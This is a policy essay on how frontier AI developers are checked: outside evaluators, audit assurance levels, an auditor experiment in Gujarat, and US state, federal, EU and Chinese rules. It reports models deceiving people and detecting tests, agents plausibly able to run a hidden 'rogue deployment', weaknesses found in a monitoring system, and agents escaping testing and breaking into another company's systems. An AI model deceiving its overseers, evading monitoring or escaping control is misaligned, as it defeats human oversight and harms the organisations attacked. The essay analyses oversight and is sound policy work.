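Nobody in the United States has a right to enter a frontier AI company comparable to that of nuclear inspectors, who could visit any American plant and report to its rivals' chief executives. Outside checks on AI companies therefore mostly happen on terms the company accepts. Government institutes test individual models. Independent evaluators, such as the non-profit METR and the London-based Apollo Research, also study particular risks inside a company. A full audit covers the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes decisions.

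| | Government institutes | Independent evaluators | Company-wide auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Models, sometimes with safeguards removed | From a few days with one model to weeks of internal data and interviews | Records, staff and systems across the company, if the company agrees |
| Stage | Mostly just before release | Before or after release, and recently during internal deployment | Ideally all stages |
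| Who pays | Taxpayers | Donors, in METR's case | Usually the company |
| Who may publish | The institute, usually after agreeing the text with the developer | The evaluator, but the company can often redact | Depends on the contract |
| After a bad finding | The developer decides what to do | The developer decides what to do | Managers and the board decide what to do |

### Government institutes

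In November 2023, Britain founded what is now the AI Security Institute. Its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), belongs to the Commerce Department and signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. Both institutes rely on developers to provide models voluntarily, and neither can block a release. They don't need the developers' money, but a company may give an institute less time with its next model if the institute embarrasses it.

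Their tests have led to repairs while taking almost no time away from development. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another trick could take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute, which had received versions of OpenAI's models without the usual safeguards, sent the company more than a dozen reports of ways around its protections against biological misuse.

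An institute does not need the developer's permission to test a model whose weights are public, or to publish the results. CAISI tested DeepSeek's models this way in September 2025 and reported that agents built on the most secure of them were 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions. However, these tests took place after the models were already available for anyone to download. A US agency also has a political interest in making Chinese products look worse than American ones, so it would help if other countries' institutes repeated the tests.

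### Independent evaluators

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it free use of their models. Its access varies a great deal. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR had ten business days with the model, the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and one interview with an Anthropic employee (METR, 2026). Anthropic could edit the summary, although METR approved the final text.

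For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that keeps running without human knowledge. The companies decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but METR stated that, apart from exceptions it noted, they had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. An assessment like this covers internal deployment, which a test just before release comes too late to do.

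Developers have chosen for themselves how to respond to bad findings, and their responses have varied. In 2025 Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4, or even use it internally, because it deceived people too often. Anthropic published the advice, changed the model's training and released a later version. In a three-week exercise, METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, found weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. OpenAI has announced that it patched the weaknesses that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

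Sometimes an outside reviewer finds fault with a company's reasoning instead of its model. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. In a review published in May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's evidence did not support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because better evidence had appeared since the model's release, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. The review therefore improved the report but came too late to affect the release, which METR would not have opposed anyway.

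METR now has more freedom to publish its assessments of Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of Anthropic's case for METR. Anthropic had the right to veto the whole review, though it removed nothing. Under stronger arrangements announced in October, six METR employees have desks in Anthropic's offices and nearly the same access as its own risk staff. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their risk analysis, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that it can still require some redactions.

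OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators similar access in September. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, which is less demanding than that promise.

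Models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. This weakens any evaluation, even one with better access, because a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently in use.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) defines a frontier AI audit as a rigorous outside check of a developer's safety and security claims, with deep access to non-public information. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) as a common scale for judging how much an audit can establish.

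| Level | What the auditor works from | What a reader may conclude | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A limited period with a particular system, and information that the company supplies | The system had the stated properties when tested, if the company's information was right | Yes, this matches the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and a look at the company as a whole | The company's practices also support its claims, and less of this rests on its word | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
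| AAL-3 | Access to all relevant systems and processes, with few assumptions taken for granted | The claims hold across the company, though serious deception remains possible | No |
| AAL-4 | Continuous verification that works even if the company tries to deceive the auditor | The company has not hidden anything that would change the verdict | No |

Auditors need more access at higher levels. This can include a model's internal workings, training records, minutes of decisions, staff interviews and figures on how the company divides its computing power. To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team might read the most sensitive material on the company's premises, or an AI system might summarise it for them.

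Brundage and colleagues argue that audits should look beyond single models because a model can cause harm without reaching the public. An auditor who finds a chatbot safe still doesn't know whether thieves could copy its weights or whether engineers let a more capable model run unsupervised. They also want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to lapse when those conditions change. For example, if a company gives a model new tools a month after the audit, the finding may no longer apply.

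Many of the contributors work for organisations that could sell or carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and the safety-testing company UL Solutions. Their stake in auditing does not make the scale less useful, because a buyer who sees "AAL-1" on a report at least knows that the auditor largely took the audited company's information on trust.

### METR inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and, if so, how much of the increase came from AI itself. The answer bears on Anthropic's threshold for automated research.

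The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 of the developer's employees and studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers and surveys. They also learned when each internal model had become available to most employees, which let them place the models on a non-public timeline. They did not ask to try the unreleased models and were not given the chance (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

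Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

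METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. Taken literally, that means AI contributed 80 percentage points of the 100% increase in a doubling of speed, so Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year.

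Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for these conclusions, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe publicly, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, Sam McCandlish, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them because the details could show other laboratories how to go faster.

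This is a legitimate reason. A public explanation of how Anthropic doubled its pace might help others do the same, which people who want to slow AI development should fear. But readers have to trust METR's interpretation, and METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team with the same access might have come up with a different number.

### What outsiders can still check

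METR's access was most useful for comparing what Anthropic told the public with what the company knew. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. In a private version of that report, it put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. Brinsa reports that METR, using figures in the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

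No test of a released model could have revealed this discrepancy. Accepting it also requires less trust than accepting the estimate of 80%, because Anthropic could easily have objected if its own report had been misquoted. Five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic declared that it had reached its threshold for automated research. The assessment may have hurried the declaration, but Anthropic had already told investors that it might meet the threshold imminently. It was also preparing to sell shares, and investors may well have welcomed news that its research was speeding up.

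Outsiders can test whether METR's main estimate is at least consistent with other facts. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which seems hard to reconcile with only a doubling of progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains how both could be true. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

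In the earlier example of a developer moving at double speed, compute and algorithms together produce an 81-fold gain each year. If compute still contributes a factor of 3, algorithms must contribute 27 instead of the usual 3, which is three years' worth of progress in one. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so tripling the rate of progress takes nine times as much work from the researchers. Cotra's range at this step is four to nine, which she then raises to about ten because the easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster.

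The match with 12 is only weakly reassuring, because Cotra's assumptions could easily give half or double the figure and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

Outsiders still can't examine some other questions. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR reached a conclusion. Without such a check, the public can't tell whether a company that promises to put more resources into safety has done so. By Brundage and colleagues' standards, METR's assessment had some features of AAL-2, such as interviews and extensive internal data, but it covered only one question and left out a record that such an audit might need.

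*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026), written before the assessment appeared, goes further and argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Financial auditors can keep a company's records private because their profession has agreed on how to read them. There is no agreed way to measure the risk that people lose control of an AI system, and researchers can develop one only if they can see and criticise one another's evidence. METR's difficulties support this view. But waiting for a mature science would leave companies to judge themselves in the meantime, and some evidence is dangerous to publish. A second evaluator with the same access, or a regulator who could read the full text, would reduce the need to trust METR without revealing anything to competitors. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz 2026) suggests that Congress subpoena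 the full text.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

All this assumes that the checker wants to find the truth. In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, economists tested what happens when a firm chooses and pays its own auditor. The state required many factories to hire an auditor each year to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. It certified the auditors and limited how many years in a row an auditor could work for the same factory.

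For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) randomly divided 473 factories into two groups for two years. One group carried on as before. In the other, each factory was assigned a random auditor, paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

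Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more honest under the new one, so the difference came from their incentives rather than their character.

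Factories under the new system also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the usual differences between factories. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from the regulator. The experiment introduced the payment, the random choice of auditor and the repeat measurements together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the improvement.

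### The auditors under the White House accord

The White House accord has each company hire its own auditor, much as Gujarat's factories did under the old system. In the Fortune article *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) objects that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could therefore keep its promise either by hiring a rigorous auditor with full access or by hiring the firm that designed its controls and giving it a narrow task that leaves out the main risks.

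Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI audits, and would profit from a rule requiring accredited auditors, but the criticism is still right. However, the article's remedies, which include minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent quality reviews, would not by themselves stop a company from choosing a lenient auditor. Gujarat had certified auditors and still got false reports. Quality reviews come closest to what worked there, provided the reviewers repeat some of the tests rather than just read the paperwork.

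Anthropic's criteria show how hard it is to define independence. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out evaluators that hold Anthropic shares or depend on the company financially or operationally. Besides METR, Anthropic has chosen the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. In December 2025, Accenture announced a partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to its business clients. Accenture is so large that the partnership hardly makes it dependent on Anthropic, but it has a commercial reason to want customers to trust Claude.

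METR isn't paid by the companies it reviews, but it still needs their permission to return, and it acknowledged that they could refuse it access if it criticised their redactions. One member of its team had also discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods before people move between companies and their auditors, in either direction, as well as standard contracts so that companies can't shop around for favourable terms.

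The six companies in the accord could copy Gujarat more directly by paying into a common fund and letting an outside body pick each company's auditor, set the scope and send a second team to repeat part of the work. There are too few qualified evaluators for a proper lottery, but the most important thing is that companies don't choose their own auditors. Repeating the work would be harder than in Gujarat, where an engineer could take another reading from the same chimney, because two competent teams can honestly disagree about how safe a model is.

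Someone would also need to act on what honest auditors found. Gujarat's auditors reported to a regulator that could close factories, so the worst polluters had a reason to pollute less. Under the accord, the auditor reports its findings to a committee of the company's own board.

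## State and federal oversight in the United States

For now, the binding American rules on how companies develop frontier models come mostly from California, New York and Illinois. These states require frontier developers to report to public officials as well as to their own boards. Congress has passed no comparable law, and President Trump has tried to stop states from making their own.

### What California requires

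Governor Gavin Newsom signed S.B. 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the law firm ZwillGen, some of the law's duties apply to everyone who trains a frontier model, defined as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Others apply only to "large" developers, which also have more than $500 million in revenue.

| Duty | Who has it | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
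| Publish a safety framework and review it every year | Large developers | The public |
| Publish a report on each new or substantially changed frontier model | All frontier developers; large ones add their risk assessments | The public |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | State officials, in confidence |
| Summarise any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers | State officials, in confidence |
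| Give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns | Large developers | The company |

The law is aimed at rare disasters. According to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), it defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The framework must describe how the company assesses and reduces such risks. If the company materially changes its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and the reasons for the change.

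The reporting deadlines of 15 days and, in emergencies, 24 hours apply to critical safety incidents. The definition, which FindLaw reproduces, covers four kinds of event:

1. someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death, injury or property damage;
2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
3. a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
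4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the fourth kind can count before anyone is harmed. If an AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone, the developer does not have to report a loss of control. Officials trying to prevent a disaster would most need to hear about near misses like this.

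The definition was broader in an earlier version of the bill. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists this and other changes that narrowed the bill before it passed. Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and made companies' assessments of internal use confidential. They also excused false statements about risk that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

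The remaining whistleblower protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish such an employee for telling the state Attorney General, a federal authority or a superior about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the act. It also may not use a contract to prevent such reports. An engineer who trains models and sees something alarming could fall outside this group. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report a breach of the law, but a company could develop a dangerous model without breaking any law.

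Only the Attorney General can seek the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. That is no more than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that counts as large. If a company could earn an extra $50 million by releasing a model a month early, without a test it promised in its framework, the maximum fine for one violation would be a fiftieth of the gain, even if the company were sure to be fined. Bad publicity might deter it more than the fine.

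### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended in spring 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours begin once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it cannot delay its report until it has finished investigating.

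California and New York differ less in their rules on internal use. Both expect a summary of risk assessments every three months unless the company proposes another reasonable schedule. In California the company only has to tell the state its schedule, while in New York officials must agree to it. CSIS notes that New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections.

Illinois's S.B. 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, closely follows the other two laws but adds a yearly independent audit. Edinger (2026), in *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, describes this as an audit of developers' safety practices, and the first audits are due in 2028. California legislators removed a similar requirement from S.B. 53. A version of the bill recorded in CalMatters Digital Democracy's *SB 53* (2025) would have required annual audits from 2030, with a summary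 for the Attorney General.

OpenAI had opposed similar bills but endorsed the Illinois one, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*. The Gujarat experiment is a reason to look closely at who chooses and pays the Illinois auditors.

### Trusting and verifying

The three laws follow an approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called "trust but verify". Companies know the most about their own models, so they design the precautions, publish them and disclose the evidence behind them. The state then checks whether their claims are true.

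*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer and colleagues, 2026), presents this approach as an answer to a dilemma much like Collingridge's, because legislators can write better rules later if the law makes companies produce evidence now. One contributor has since joined the California office that receives the incident reports, and others have joined Anthropic and OpenAI, so several of them have a stake in the approach.

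John Bailey makes a related argument in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three states. He considers mandatory transparency the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The speed of change is a reason to let companies choose the tests, but it doesn't justify leaving the results unchecked.

California has done little of this checking so far. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group campaigns for stricter rules, but Governor Newsom also said the law "does a little, not enough".

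Singer and colleagues say that how well the approach works will depend on several decisions, including how much detail to expect in a framework and how to sort incident reports. Vague promises are hard to enforce, and companies have little incentive to make precise ones. The Office of Emergency Services, which also handles wildfires and earthquakes, receives the incident reports and must decide which are urgent, with few independent evaluators to call on. Singer and colleagues also say that California needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents and to prepare for AI that fully automates its own development.

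### Is there a safety standard?

None of the three laws states how safe a model must be before a company trains, uses or releases it. The employment law firm Fisher Phillips notes in *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* that S.B. 53 does not prescribe a testing regime either. A company could publish a framework with very high risk thresholds, follow it exactly and still release a model that most experts consider dangerous.

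The laws make it harder for a company to ignore its own framework, because breaking a published promise becomes an offence. This is the main change for companies that already had frameworks. California's emergency office, Cal OES, acknowledges on its page about the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, that the major developers had adopted frameworks voluntarily, but says that not all of them report consistently or in enough detail. The effect should be greater on companies with poor frameworks or none, which now have to write something that critics can compare with Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

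S.B. 53 covers internal deployment, which most earlier rules did not. According to a Carnegie Endowment (2025) analysis, a company's framework must explain how the company assesses and reduces risks before using a model extensively in its own work. The framework must also address the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Officials then receive periodic summaries.

However, officials receive only the company's summary of its own assessment, and the act gives them no power to delay the model's use. Because the summaries come every three months, a company could start using a new model for internal research and be well into building its successor before officials learn about the first one.

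### What a threshold of 10^26 operations catches

Under S.B. 53, a company becomes a frontier developer by training a single model with more than 10^26 operations, but most of its duties then apply only to models above that threshold. It has to report incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models" and summarise the risks of using those models internally. Anthropic says most of its 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so the law may well cover the company, but most of these duties would not apply to most of those models.

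A company could train one model with 2 × 10^26 operations and, using better methods, a more capable one with 5 × 10^25. Staff might use the second model for most of their research. If that model deceived its developers and evaded their monitoring, S.B. 53 would not require the company to report it, because the model is below the law's compute threshold. A careful company would probably choose to apply its framework to all its models, but the law adds little for those below the threshold.

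When California was debating S.B. 1047 in 2024, critics argued that a fixed compute threshold would come to include routine models and miss smaller ones with dangerous abilities (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A lower threshold would help for a while. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train now could be matched with about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. The threshold of 10^25 that Anthropic wants would therefore delay the problem by about two years, or little more than one if efficiency improves sixfold each year.

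A law could instead let officials update its definition of the models it covers. An early version of S.B. 53 would have given the Attorney General this power, but the final law leaves updates to the legislature. Another option is to let officials designate smaller models, as the EU can, but this works only if someone has tested what those models can do.

Another Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper proposes regulating the company instead of the model. Banks and insurers already work under such rules because their products change quickly. A law covering every large business that develops the most powerful AI would include all of Anthropic's internal models, however much compute they took to train. This approach fits the evidence from 2026 better than a compute threshold does. However, a small company with an efficient method might build a dangerous model before its revenue or spending brought it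 under the law. A legislature could cover both cases by applying the main duties to large companies and adding a capability test for everyone else.

The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a wide definition would also burden developers of models that pose little danger. Even a modest reporting duty can mean that a small company has to hire a lawyer, while the same duty is trivial for OpenAI or Google. The revenue test in S.B. 53 is therefore sensible, even though the compute test has become outdated.

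### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the San Francisco Superior Court over break-ins by its AI agents. The main example is the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two much older and more general laws and does not name S.B. 53 as its legal basis.

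The first is the law of public nuisance, which lets the state act against conduct that harms or endangers the community. Bonta argues that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew were dangerous, tested them in an environment with known flaws and, in the weeks before the attack, missed signs that agents had already escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

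The second is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices. OpenAI had told the public that it tested models in secure environments and monitored them closely. Bonta says these statements were misleading and that the company broke its own internal policies. He wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the dangerous practices and pay civil penalties.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has found. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, also quotes him as saying that the company takes the problem seriously and will keep working with the Attorney General's office. Pusateri makes a fair point about Bonta's choice of defendant, but the fact that other companies have the same problem is a weak defence if the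 conduct was illegal.

No court had ruled on the claims by late November. The nuisance claim may be harder to prove, because OpenAI can argue that attacks on a few organisations did not harm the public at large, but California courts have extended the doctrine before, against makers of lead paint. The deception claim depends mostly on comparing what OpenAI said with what it did, and Bonta needs documents to do that. He complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material and a few dozen redacted messages.

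The choice of laws makes sense because S.B. 53 defines an incident narrowly and its maximum penalty would hardly affect OpenAI. Most of the 80 losses of control would not count unless someone was physically hurt. Outsiders can't tell whether the company reported any of them, because the reports are confidential. If Bonta wins an order on how OpenAI must test its models, the order would restrict the company's internal work far more directly than the disclosure law does. But such a case can take years, and OpenAI will have replaced the models many times by then.

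California is also considering stricter rules. In September, after the summer's incidents, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024 (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The agencies had to consider mandatory independent verification, auditors based inside companies, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). On 7 December, legislators introduced several bills, including S.B. 27, which would let the state limit how much computing power companies devote to AI research. California laws normally take effect the January after they pass, so most of these bills would not apply before 2028 unless two-thirds of legislators agreed to speed them up.

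### What the federal government has done

Federal AI policy in June 2026 included both voluntary and mandatory measures. Companies could lawfully refuse the 30-day review in Trump's executive order, but Anthropic had to comply when the Commerce Department abruptly restricted foreigners' access to Fable and Mythos.

The Commerce Department used export controls, under which giving sensitive technology to a foreigner inside the United States has long counted as an export. The government can use these powers quickly, and companies take them seriously. But they are poorly suited to making models safer because they govern who gets a technology rather than how it behaves, and an American citizen can misuse a model as easily as anyone else. The restriction slowed access for some users until negotiations ended it.

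Congress has not made safety reviews mandatory. On 29 September, the day Trump and the companies signed the White House accord, opponents blocked a bill that would have done so.

Much of the federal effort has gone into overriding state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and a second attempt in Congress also failed. On 11 December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order threatening to withhold federal money from states whose AI laws conflict with national policy. In March 2026 the White House published a framework for the "minimally burdensome" federal standard it wants Congress to enact in place of state rules (Hayden, 2026, *Patchwork or Consensus?*).

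An executive order can't repeal a state law, but the threat of losing money can change what legislators do. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* says the December order led Colorado, Utah and Texas to withdraw or narrow legislation. Colorado had already postponed its AI law before the order, so federal pressure was probably not the only cause there. California, New York and Illinois went ahead with legislation despite the order. The Justice Department also has a task force that challenges state AI laws in court.

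The main proposal in Congress is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. It would turn the three states' approach into federal law. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), it would also override, for three years after it passed, state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Nobody had formally introduced it by early December, and a new Congress begins on 3 January 2027.

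OpenAI supports a similar exchange, which it calls "reverse federalism". According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the company wants Congress to copy the AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, then stop states from adding their own. The plan would also strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation so that the government could evaluate frontier models and measure how far AI is improving itself.

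### One national rule or many

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026), a response to Senator Maria Cantwell's frontier AI framework, Juan Londono of the Cato Institute argues that a federal law could help consumers and industry only if it replaces state rules, because a patchwork of state laws is costly and confusing. There are other reasons to prefer federal rules. A model released in California is available in every other state, so California's legislators in effect make rules for people who cannot vote them out. Federal agencies also have classified information about foreign threats that state offices lack.

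The patchwork has so far been less of a burden than this suggests, at least for frontier developers. The three laws are similar, their heaviest duties fall on a handful of rich companies, and a developer that reports within 72 hours meets both New York's deadline and California's ordinary one. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) points out that all three states let developers meet certain duties by complying with an equivalent federal standard. If Congress passed a good law, much of the duplication could disappear without a ban on state rules. But the burden could grow quickly if states adopt differing versions of California's newer bills.

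When he signed the Illinois law, Pritzker defended state action by saying that Congress and the president ought to pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). States can also try different rules and show Congress which ones work. Illinois, for example, will learn whether mandatory audits uncover problems, and New York will learn whether 72 hours is enough time to prepare a useful report.

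The strongest objection to the federal draft is that if Congress passed it in mid-2027, states could not regulate model development again until mid-2030. Unless the federal version kept the Illinois audits, the country would lose more than two years of them. States also could not respond to new dangers at a time when AI may change faster than ever. The general laws in Bonta's suit would probably survive because they do not specifically regulate AI, but courts apply them slowly and after the event.

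Congress could avoid most of this by setting a minimum that states may exceed, as it has done in much of environmental law. Companies would object that they still had to follow the strictest state's rules. That burden is real but small for companies of this size, and it seems justified until a federal law requires at least as much as the states already do.

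## Binding rules in the European Union and China

Under California's S.B. 53, officials receive reports but cannot examine or delay a model. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has had both powers since August 2026. In China, companies have needed official clearance since 2023 before offering a generative AI service to the public. The EU and Chinese rules focus on the point when a company brings a model to market, so they constrain training and internal deployment less.

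### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act divides general-purpose models into two groups by how dangerous they are. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate text, speech, images or video. Every developer that supplies such a model in the EU must keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of its training data. Developers that publish a model's weights under a free licence are exempt from the first two duties, but only if the model is in the less dangerous group.

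The other group is models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes this risk for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, though a developer can argue that its model is an exception. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that a model will reach it, so the Commission can hear about a large model while it is still in training. *Article 55* also requires these developers to evaluate their models, reduce risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The evaluations must include simulated attacks, and the security must protect the hardware as well as the model.

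CSIS finds that the EU rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than any US state law, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. The lower threshold would catch a capable model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, which S.B. 53 misses. But it still misses some efficient models. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token, or word fragment, that the model learns from. DeepSeek reported that V3, the model underlying R1, has 37 billion active parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to

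6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations,

a third of the EU threshold, although R1 outscored GPT-4.5 on Epoch AI's index. When the Commission designates a smaller model, it can consider things like the model's test results and its number of business users.

### The Code of Practice

Independent experts drafted the voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which explains how a developer can meet the Act's duties. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A company that signs it agrees to:

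1. write a safety framework, review it at least once a year and give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy;
2. identify the model's risks, which must include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation;
3. analyse each risk through evaluations, forecasts and other evidence;
4. decide whether the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin, and go ahead with development, release or use only if they are;
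5. add safeguards to the model and protect its weights from theft;
6. send the AI Office a report on the model by the time of its release, or in some cases up to 15 working days later;
7. put named people in charge of each risk, monitor the model after release and report serious incidents.

The fourth step resembles the promises to pause that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have weakened in their own frameworks. However, as under the American state laws, each company decides how much risk is acceptable. The AI Office also does not approve models in advance, and it may first read the report on a model after the public has started using that model.

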